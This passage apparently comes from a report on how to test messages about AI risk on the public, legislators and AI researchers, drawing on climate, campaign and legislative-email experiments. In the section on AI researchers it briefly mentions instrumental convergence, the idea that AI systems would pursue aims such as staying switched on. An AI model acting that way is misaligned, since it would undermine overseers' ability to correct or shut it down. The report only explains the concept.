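Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, did this with 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one of 11 strategies that experts had proposed for encouraging climate action, or to a control group that read a literary passage. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a climate fact on social media. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task. The researchers paid to have a real tree planted for each page a participant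 completed.

| Outcome | Strategy that did best | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer to home | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies, 0 to 100 | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points |
| Willingness to share a climate fact | "Doom and gloom" messages | 12.1% |
| Pages of the tree-planting task | None | None |

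A different strategy performed best on each of the first three outcomes, and all three strategies appeared to reduce tree planting. Among people with low or moderate belief in climate change, the doom-and-gloom messages also appeared to reduce support for climate policies. Similarly, a campaign that judged an alarming clip about AI by how many people said they would share it could end up widely spreading a clip that makes sceptical viewers less willing to support a law.

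The fall in tree planting may be partly a product of the survey. The strategies that reduced it also took the longest, and people who have just spent five minutes writing a letter may have no patience left for a dull task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five of the strategies appeared to increase tree planting. This is weak evidence, because the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people took, and people who read slowly and carefully may also be more willing to plant trees. The task's eight-page limit could also have contributed, because about half of the participants completed all eight pages, and a strategy could easily lower their total but not raise it.

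If impatience is the main explanation, a campaign can learn little from the result about what people do a week after seeing its film. A task that measures effort inside a survey has its own biases, and researchers can't assume that it predicts action outside the survey just because it is harder than ticking a box.

In all 12 groups, people who supported climate policies more strongly planted more trees. This doesn't show that raising support raises planting, because writing the letter raised support but appeared to reduce planting. The people who already cared most were probably also the most willing to do the task, and a small increase in someone's support doesn't make them equally willing. In a linked study, academics predicted the strategies' effects on Americans' beliefs and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on behaviour.

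Messages may still produce action. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* describes another tournament, in which some strategies motivated people more than others. Feedback on a person's own carbon footprint, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund promote, did not change behaviour.

### A story that raised donations

Page and colleagues looked for a message that would get people to act on climate policy. They recruited Americans who accepted that climate change is mostly caused by humans but hadn't noticed the government making much progress on it. All of them first watched a video about emissions targets. A third, the control group, then watched a second video about American climate goals and projected emissions. Another third watched a version of that second video that also covered the Inflation Reduction Act, the large climate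 law Congress passed in August 2022. The last third learned about the law and then watched a five-minute cartoon in which a young woman, angry that her dog has died in a heatwave, helps to build a climate march that leads to a new law. The researchers wrote the story and had it animated for about $11,000.

Learning about the law slightly strengthened people's belief that the government responds to citizens, by 0.07 SD, but had no detectable effect on any action. It also reduced their desire for further government action by 0.11 SD, perhaps because they now thought the problem was being dealt with. Adding the story strengthened the belief in government responsiveness by another 0.51 SD and increased some actions.

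| Action | Control group | Effect of adding the story |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to climate lobbying from a possible $80 | $14.94 | +$2.88 |
| Clicking a link to a map of climate marches | About 8% | +4.3 points |
| Clicking through to a site for emailing Congress | 15% | None detected |
| Downloading a guide to contacting legislators, days later | 21% | None detected |

The story raised the share of people who donated anything by a tenth, but the data don't show whether it also moved people to write to Congress. The researchers could rule out only a change of more than 2.3 percentage points in clicks through to the email site, and a rise of a tenth in those clicks would be 1.5 points. The effect on interest in marches, the kind of action the story depicted, is clearer, though the researchers measured clicks rather than attendance.

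One to four days later, Page and colleagues used a different researcher's account to invite the same people to a survey on political activity. No participant indicated that they had connected the two studies, and those who had seen the story still offered $1.41 more to climate lobbying, so it is unlikely that they were only trying to please the researchers. But they offered $3.02 more in total to four causes, and the increase for a free-market lobbying group was also statistically significant. The story may have made people more willing to fund political causes in general, which would be less useful to a climate campaign than the first result suggests.

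The experiment doesn't show that fiction works better than facts, because the information was about what a law would do to emissions, while the story was about ordinary people getting a law passed. A plain article arguing that marches work might have had some of the same effect. The sample was also 59% Democrats and only 9% Republicans. For AI risk, the result suggests testing messages that show people how they could affect policy, since many already want rules on AI but may doubt that anyone would listen to them.

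### The film that fewer people watch

Page and colleagues told participants that ten of them, chosen at random, would earn $5 for each correct answer to questions about the videos. This was a sensible way to make sure that people watched closely, but a campaign can't pay the whole public to do so. Forced exposure also removes the competition for attention, so two messages that hold attention equally well in a survey may perform very differently when people come across them on their phones.

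Suppose a campaign has one film about extinction and another about jobs. In a survey where everyone has to watch, the extinction film raises support for a law by 5 points and the jobs film by 3. The campaign then places each film in the social media feeds of a million people, who can scroll past it.

| | Extinction film | Jobs film |
|---|---|---|
| People who could watch it | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
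| Share who watch it through | 8% | 20% |
| Effect on those who watch | 5 points | 3 points |
| New supporters | 4,000 | 6,000 |

The extinction film is more persuasive but produces fewer supporters because fewer people watch it. A campaign could measure viewership cheaply by running both films for a day, then combine the figures with the survey results as the table does.

The combination works only if people who choose to watch respond like people assigned to watch. If most of the 8% who choose the extinction film already believe that AI could end humanity, the film might move them by only 2 points, for 1,600 new supporters. If they are curious and undecided, it might move them by 8 points, for 6,400, and the extinction film would be ahead again. Researchers can better estimate which film would win more supporters by giving survey participants a skip button. They would need to compare everyone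 offered one film with everyone offered the other, including those who skipped, because the people who finish the extinction film may differ from those who finish the jobs film.

Interviewing people from the two audiences to measure the result directly would be far too expensive. The films raise support by 0.4 and 0.6 points, averaged across everyone who could have watched. Detecting that 0.2-point difference would take about a million interviews per film, by the 16/d² rule.

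### What attention costs

Chen and colleagues included the cost of getting people's attention when they compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Besides the experiment on college fees, they ran one with 5,267 people on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, using real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Again they found no consistent evidence that the chatbot persuaded more people than the video did. The cost of persuading a voter therefore depended mostly on the cost of getting someone to watch or chat, and on how much of the survey effect remains outside the survey.

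| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Share of survey effect assumed to survive | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video as a YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Chatbot, recruiting through Prolific | $2.39 | 100% | $48 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 100% | $53 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |

The chatbot looks cheaper on these figures because Chen and colleagues assumed that it keeps all of its effect outside the survey, while the video keeps a hundredth of its effect. They acknowledge this assumption as a limitation. If both kept the same share, the video would be roughly 50 to 75 times cheaper per persuaded voter. The chatbot is cheaper only if the video's share is less than about 2% of the chatbot's.

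Some difference is reasonable, because a person who chooses to talk to a chatbot is paying attention, while an advertisement that viewers can't skip may play when nobody is watching. But the Prolific participants engaged more with the chatbot than the people who came through Meta, so the chatbot's effect probably shrinks as well. The price of showing the video is also uncertain. Campaign practitioners estimated $50 per thousand viewings in an election season, while Google's figures ranged from $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, the video would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if only 1% of its effect survived.

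The chatbot is also hard to scale up. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and if the chatbot talked to all of them, it would gain an estimated 5,500 votes. A campaign on AI risk that is considering a persuasive chatbot should first find out how many people will talk to it.

### What happens when real campaigns contact voters

Chen and colleagues were pessimistic about advertising because of the results of many field experiments, in which a real campaign contacts a randomly chosen group of voters in the ordinary way and leaves a control group alone. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 of these with nine of their own, run with the door-to-door canvassing organisation Working America in 2015 and 2016. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and canvassing have zero effect on which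 candidate people choose in a general election. They give the same estimate for television and online advertising, based on less evidence.

The design of these experiments makes it unlikely that each side's campaigning persuades people and the other side's cancels it out. An opposing campaign doesn't know which voters the researchers assigned to which group, so its replies reach the treated voters and the control group alike. If the contact had worked, the treated voters would still have differed from the control group.

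Kalla and Broockman found several exceptions:

- Contact many months before an election often changed people's preferences when researchers measured them straight away. The effect decayed before election day, and the same tactics usually stopped working when campaigns used them close to the vote.
- Contact had meaningful effects in primaries and in ballot measures, where voters decide on a proposal directly. In neither case does a party label tell people how to vote.
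- Campaigns could persuade some voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side spent heavily on finding people who would care.

Working America found such voters by experiment. Early in the campaign, it canvassed at random, looked for groups that responded, and moved its canvassers to them. In one state this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polling and intuition, according to *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), the researchers' summary for practitioners. Groups sometimes look persuadable in one experiment by chance, but follow-up studies found that these voters stayed persuadable until election day. The method didn't work in every election, and few organisations could afford it.

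A campaign for an AI law resembles a ballot measure more than a presidential race, as long as the parties haven't taken opposite sides. The zero estimate is therefore a warning about what could happen if AI becomes a party issue, not a forecast for AI messages. Nickerson and Rogers (2020) similarly argue in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think* that some research finding larger effects isolates one part of a campaign from the noise of real politics, or takes place when voters aren't yet thinking as members of a party.

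### Why effects are small when people already know a lot

The zero has at least two possible explanations. Voters may be so loyal to their party that they ignore new information, or they may consider it but already know so much that one more message hardly matters.

A numerical example illustrates the second explanation. Suppose a person's opinion on a subject, from 0 to 100, is the average of everything they have heard about it. Someone who has heard four things that average 50 moves to 60 after hearing a message worth 100. Someone who has heard 49 things that average 50 moves only to 51 after hearing the same message. Both people treat the new information in the same way, but it has ten times as much effect on the person who had heard less.

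Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested the two explanations, party loyalty and prior knowledge, in four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential election, with 113,742 people and 291 messages. In a single election, voters can know much more about one candidate than another, while their party loyalty stays the same. If loyalty were the whole explanation, messages about either candidate should be equally persuasive. But voters were easier to persuade with information about candidates they knew less about, which supports the knowledge explanation.

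That should encourage campaigns on AI risk, since most people have heard less about AI policy than about presidential candidates. It also implies that the advantage will shrink as people hear more. But participants in these survey experiments were shown the messages, so the results help explain why people do or don't accept a message, but not how a campaign can get their attention.

### Whether a small effect is worth having

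Defenders of mass advertising reply that a tiny effect on each person can add up to a large one across a huge audience. According to Chen and colleagues' figures, a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people. It would cost $2.1 million at $50 per thousand views, and an effect of 0.05 percentage points would produce 21,000 votes, enough to decide a close election if they fell in the right places.

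The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can check the 0.05-point effect it assumes. By the 16/d² rule, a simple experiment would need about 16 million people in each group to detect an effect that small, and the researchers would have to learn how all of them voted. A field experiment that finds no effect therefore can't rule it out. If a tenth of the 0.8-point effect that Hewitt and colleagues found for presidential advertisements persisted outside the survey, nearly any field experiment would miss that too. A loss of 21,000 votes would be just as hard to detect as a gain. A campaign can still reasonably buy the advertising if its best guess is that the advertising will help, but it should treat the 21,000 votes as a figure calculated from an assumed effect, not a measured one.

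Small effects also matter more for some outcomes than for others. A few thousand votes can decide a close election. Public support for a law has no such threshold, and legislators who ignore 80% support won't respond to 80.05%. Calls to Congress are somewhere in between. If one viewer in 10,000 phoned who otherwise wouldn't have, 42 million viewers would produce 4,200 extra calls, or about eight for each of the 535 members of Congress if spread evenly.

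### Testing AI messages by what people do

Johanna measured views, as did Hou and colleagues. Social Change Lab used an index of willingness to act, and Hoes and Gilardi came slightly closer to measuring action by asking about a petition. A campaign that already has a mailing list can measure action itself at low cost. It could randomly assign subscribers to receive an email about extinction, an email about jobs or no email. Both emails would ask for a signature on the same petition, and the campaign would then count signatures.

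This kind of test is easier than an opinion survey because the campaign can see whether each person signed without interviewing anyone. If 1% of people who receive one email sign and 1.2% of those who receive the other do, about 43,500 people per email are enough to detect the difference 80% of the time. The group that gets no email shows how many people would have found the petition anyway. The campaign has to divide signatures by the number of people it sent each email to, not the number who opened it, because a subject line about extinction may lead fewer people to open the email, but those who do may be more willing to sign.

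Subscribers already agree with the campaign, so the email that works best on them may not work best on strangers. Social media advertisements reach more strangers, but the platforms choose who sees each advertisement, partly by predicting who will respond. Two advertisements can therefore reach different kinds of people even when the campaign sets the same audience for both. Randomly assigning whole towns avoids this problem because the campaign can compare signatures or calls from every town, regardless of who saw the advertisement there. This method needs many towns because the uncertainty depends mostly on the number of towns rather than the number of people in them.

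The campaign should also choose which action to measure before the test starts. Signatures are convenient for a test because they are plentiful and easy to count, but a legislator may care more about phone calls. If the extinction email produces more signatures and the jobs email produces more calls, the campaign can't tell which email worked better without knowing whether the legislator responds more to signatures or to calls.

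## Whether findings about the public carry over to legislators and experts

A law on AI needs the votes of legislators, who may ask AI researchers whether the danger is real. Legislators, officials and AI researchers are elites, meaning people with direct influence on AI policy or development. Nearly all the experiments described so far recruited ordinary adults, so a campaign that has found a good message for the public still has to decide whether to use it in a meeting with a senator.

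Elites might respond differently because they have already heard more about AI risk. One more message may add little, just as it may do little to change voters' views of a well-known presidential candidate. At Soares's Harvard talk, none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate of the extinction risk. Elites may also be more confident in their opinions and quicker to dismiss those of outsiders.

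Legislators also differ from the public in ways that have little to do with persuasion. Staff often open a legislator's mail and decide what to pass on, so some messages never reach the legislator. A legislator who reads a message and agrees with it still has to answer to voters and party leaders. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that American state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians when setting their agendas, and that politically engaged partisans in their own states have a stronger influence. A legislator's vote therefore may not show whether a message persuaded them.

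### How often elites and the public respond differently

A 2022 reassessment by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer suggests that people often overstate how differently political elites and the public respond. He gathered experiments that researchers had run on both the public and elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. Of the 162 pairs of treatment effects he compared, 39 differed significantly. After he corrected for the number of tests, only 19 did, which left 88% with no significant difference.

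Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of American leaders and the public in surveys from 1975 to 2018. Their opinions matched much more closely after he adjusted for demographic differences. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from the kinds of people who become leaders.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, rechecked the experiments. They removed placebos and other unsuitable comparisons, combined similar comparisons, and then looked separately at the treatments that had a significant effect on at least one group.

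| Comparisons included | Number | Significant difference between elites and public, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 162 | 19 (12%) |
| After removing unsuitable cases and combining similar ones | 90 | 21 (23%) |
| Only treatments that significantly affected the public | 28 | 12 (43%) |
| Only treatments that significantly affected elites | 30 | 19 (63%) |

Elites and the public may match in many of Kertzer's 162 pairs only because the treatments affected neither group. Guntermann and Lenz conclude that political scientists need more experiments with real effects before they can say confidently that the two groups respond alike.

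The 63% figure probably exaggerates in the other direction. Elite samples are often small, with 50 people or fewer in some of this collection's studies. Statistically significant effects in small samples tend to be overestimates, which also inflates the difference from the public. Small samples can also miss real differences. With 100 elites and 1,000 members of the public, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the groups' effects only if that difference is at least about 0.6 SD.

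Rand Paul's flat-tax op-ed clearly moved policy professionals and Mechanical Turk workers in the same direction, but it moved the professionals only about half as far. A campaign could reasonably expect the same pattern for a decent argument about AI. It would still have to test its drafts on both the public and legislators to learn whether the same draft works best for both, just as it would with different groups of citizens.

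In five experiments, Curtis Bram of the University of Texas at Dallas found that local politicians, state legislators and members of the public were similarly willing to entrench their own party's power. The experiments concern self-interest rather than persuasion, but they give another reason to doubt that holding office makes people reason completely differently.

### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

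Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested messages about AI directly on legislators' offices in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, inviting legislators to a webinar on AI that December. They randomly assigned each office one of six versions of the email, each pairing one of three strategies with one of two frames.

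The strategies were:

- **Narrative:** a story, such as the growing rivalry between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of a man named Robert Williams because of facial recognition.
- **Expert information:** neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet.
- **Control:** basic background on the think tank, with a link to its website.

One frame stressed economic and technological competition, and the other stressed ethical and social implications. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

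Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28% and narratives increased it by 34%. The two frames were equally engaging. These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to the control email. The table applies the increases to three invented control rates.

| Control offices that engage | With expert information | With a narrative | Extra offices per 1,000 narrative emails |
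|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 7 |
| 10% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 34 |
| 30% | 38.4% | 40.2% | 102 |

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) describes a follow-up survey in which the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators a questionnaire about AI. Only 129 offices, or about 2%, took part. This response rate isn't a substitute for the control rate in the email experiment, because answering a questionnaire takes much more effort than clicking a link.

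Schiff and Schiff conclude that narratives are just as effective as expert information. The gap between them was small, so this is a fair reading, but the experiment may not rule out a moderate difference. If the control rate was 10% and each strategy went to a third of the offices, the gap was 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.3 to +2.5. An advantage of 2.5 points would be useful to a campaign.

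The increases may also come partly from what the emails linked to. Even a reader who learned nothing from the email would be more tempted to click on a story about a wrongful arrest than on a link to an organisation's website. The experiment measured the effect of each whole email, including the link.

Schiff and Schiff report that ethical arguments were as engaging as economic ones for both Democratic and Republican legislators. This supports using either frame with both parties, at least to get their attention. Engagement was also higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, so staff may help a message get noticed as well as filter it out. Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more too. The researchers couldn't randomly assign a state's resources or its history of AI laws, so other differences between states may explain these patterns.

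A click shows that someone in the office found the email interesting enough to open a link. That person may have been an assistant, and may have wanted to know what the other side was arguing. Receiving the message is the first step from message to policy, and survey experiments usually skip it. This experiment measures part of that step, but not whether the legislator's view changed or how the legislator later voted. A narrative could get more clicks and still persuade fewer of its readers.

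The study's frames and timing also limit what a campaign on AI risk can conclude from it. The researchers compared competition with ethics rather than extinction with job losses, and they did so in 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. Offices that had never dealt with AI then may have dealt with it many times since.

*Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes research at Penn State in which policymakers were more likely to engage with emails about substance use research when the sender shared their own experience of substance use. The Schiff and Schiff narratives, by contrast, were about other people or countries. A campaign could test whether an email from an engineer who left an AI company does better than an email from an organisation with the same facts.

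Tests on legislators have a limit that surveys of the public don't, because a campaign can't recruit more legislators. If a test divided 7,300 state offices between two frames and about 10% clicked, it could reliably detect only a gap of about 2 percentage points or more. Congress has 535 voting members, and even if all of them answered a yes-or-no question about a law, the frames would have to differ by about 12 points for a test to detect the difference reliably. An experiment on members of Congress alone therefore couldn't rank two good drafts that perform almost equally well.

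Campaigns therefore rely on experience from meetings, which doesn't show whether a different message would have worked better. ControlAI has won over more than a hundred British parliamentarians with a message about extinction. This shows that the message doesn't prevent politicians from giving their support, but nobody knows how many would have signed up after a meeting about jobs.

### What AI researchers do with a reading about risk

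AI researchers can influence policy by advising legislators, and some of them build the systems a law would regulate. In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about their views on risk, in an early attempt to learn what they find convincing. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Gates reported that machine-learning researchers prefer more technical, less philosophical material written for people in their field, usually by other machine-learning researchers. That preference is a sensible guide for a first draft, but it is a form of perceived persuasiveness, so it doesn't show that technical readings change more minds. Researchers' sense of how fast AI is progressing has also changed since the interviews, partly because of ChatGPT.

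Severin Field, who ran the later survey, used random assignment. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements about AI on a five-point scale, read a short passage and rated the statements again. The passage was one of four:

- an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the problem of keeping AI under control
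- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which deals mainly with the dangers of other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future
- a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention existential risk, which served as the baseline.

The slight shift towards concern was too uncertain to show that any reading had worked. Field suggests that experts hold firm worldviews and resist changing them. The data fit that explanation, but they would also fit if some readings were quite a bit more persuasive than others. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. By the 16/d² rule, the survey could reliably detect a difference between two passages only of 0.85 SD or more, which is a full point on the five-point scale for the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI.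 Adjusting for people's first answers might reduce that minimum to about 0.6 SD. The op-eds that Coppock, Ekins and Kirby tested moved the public by about 0.5 SD immediately after reading, so Field could easily have missed an effect that large.

Random assignment makes the comparison between passages fair for the people who took part, provided the passages didn't affect who dropped out, but those people may still not be typical of AI researchers. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If only half of the people Field invited agreed, but they were a little over three times as likely to respond as the rest, the result would still have been 77%. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

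The averages for AI safety researchers are even less reliable, because only roughly ten responded (about 9% of the sample) and most came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. On average, they rated their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 among academics. The difference is large enough to be believable, but it is unsurprising because people who choose to work on AI safety are likely to think the risks are serious.

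Field's most useful finding for communicators may be that many experts knew little about AI safety. One example is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results of *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 21% of experts knew the concept at least fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The abstract instead describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it.

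People who knew the term better were less likely to think others exaggerate the risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Field thinks some scepticism may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the research, in which case campaigners could reduce it by supplying information. But the correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and the safety researchers in the sample both know the terms and worry about the risk. The correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The randomised readings were a more direct test of whether information changes experts' minds, but they were too few and too short to settle the question.

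A sample this small is good for finding objections. Some participants complained about drawing conclusions from trend lines, and one pointed out that by the same logic transistors would eventually become impossibly small. Another saw no evidence in the reading, only "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing. A campaign could use these reactions to rewrite a briefing for researchers, then test the new version on a few hundred more researchers. The sample is too small to show that Russell's text persuades experts better than Aschenbrenner's.

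### Whether public attention reaches Congress

A campaign may not need to persuade legislators directly if they follow the public. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of this in about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He sorted the tweets by frame (innovation, ethics or international competition), counted them each week, and used models that allow for trends in each series to check whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

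| Subject of the tweets | Rise in Congress's tweets when the public's rise by one standard deviation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The 22.4% rise is small in absolute terms, at about one and a half extra tweets a week from all of Congress. In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's tweets was associated with an increase of only 2.4% in the public's.

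Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when people discuss AI in general or its economic side. The estimate for ethics isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show it differs from the estimate for innovation. If the two estimates are independent, the gap of 7 percentage points between them has a 95% confidence interval from about −17 to +31. Public concern about ethics could have had as much influence as public enthusiasm for innovation, or much less.

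The public was probably not the main source of Congress's interest in ethics. Over the three years, the ethics share of Congress's AI tweets rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%. Members of Congress probably heard about the subject from other sources, such as journalists, researchers or campaign groups.

The study can't establish that the public's tweets caused Congress's, because a product launch or news story could have prompted both in the same week. In Schiff's second model, the public's tweets predicted Congress's in the following two weeks and accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in Congress's attention. This makes it less likely that Congress was leading the public, but legislators may just react to the same news a week later than the public. Schiff warns against a strictly causal reading and cites research by Barberá and colleagues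 on 100 policy topics, in which the general public did not lead Congress's priorities.

People who use the hashtag #AI are also not typical of the public. Many probably work in technology or follow it closely, and few voters were thinking about AI in 2017. The result is compatible with Congress listening to enthusiasts and ignoring everyone else.

If public attention influences Congress, a campaign should care about which message gets people talking as well as which one raises support. Few tests of AI messages measure whether they get people talking. In the 63-country climate experiment, different strategies were most effective at increasing sharing and policy support.

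Legislators also have to notice what the public thinks. The Niskanen Center's podcast summary *Elites misperceive the public* (2024) describes Alexander Furnas's finding that officials, lobbyists and media figures assume public opinion is closer to their own than it is. An official who thinks human extinction from AI is a fantasy may therefore assume that voters agree, even if polls show otherwise. A campaign that has changed public opinion might still have to show officials evidence of the change.

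### When AI becomes a party issue

Public support is also less likely to become law if the parties take opposite sides. Jacobson and colleagues studied how this division began among American state legislators, using the survey of 129 offices and the histories of AI laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

In the survey, which ran in late 2021 and early 2022, Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about how to regulate AI than about its risks. About 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

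The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. If all of them answered, the 29-point gap on regulation has a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 46 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The 6-point gap on risks has an interval from about −10 to +22, so we can't conclude that the parties were equally concerned. Respondents resembled state legislators as a whole in sex and years in office, though somewhat more of them were Republicans, but they may have been much more interested in AI than the 98% of legislators who didn't take part.

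Legislative histories show how a frame can affect what a legislature passes. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied that there was a problem. The bill's Republican sponsor then emphasised transparency, saying that people should at least be able to see inside the "black box". This made agreement easier, but the bill passed unanimously only after legislators had weakened it by removing the requirement to show that the software was free from bias.

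A message test that holds the policy constant can't show whether an argument would lead legislators to choose a weaker policy. Suppose a campaign finds that arguments about transparency win more support for a licensing law than arguments about extinction. In a legislature, opponents could accept the case for transparency and offer a disclosure rule with no licences. Soares has a similar worry, that people alarmed about smaller harms will never ask governments to stop the race to superintelligence.

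In Illinois, a later proposal on AI in hiring divided legislators more than an earlier one had. Both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews and to get their consent. In 2021, a small group of Republicans voted against a proposal requiring companies to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied on AI to choose whom to interview. The second proposal was still mild, since it had no means of enforcement.

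Who speaks for a bill may also matter. Colorado's 2021 law on AI in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote. Civil rights and consumer groups had testified for it, insurance associations had opposed it or asked for radical changes, and no academics had testified. A year later, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, and it won more Republican votes. In the survey, Republicans and Democrats were about equally willing to listen to academics on AI's ethical implications, but Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did.

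Jacobson and colleagues treat the academics as one possible reason for the difference in Colorado. But the second bill restricted police and schools instead of insurers, and industry opposed it much less. The researchers studied only laws that passed, so they can't show whether similar bills failed despite academics' support. A campaign could test whether that support matters by sending state offices the same summary of a bill and randomly naming academics, a civil rights group or nobody as its supporters. It would need to ask for something more revealing than a click, such as a meeting or a public statement of support.
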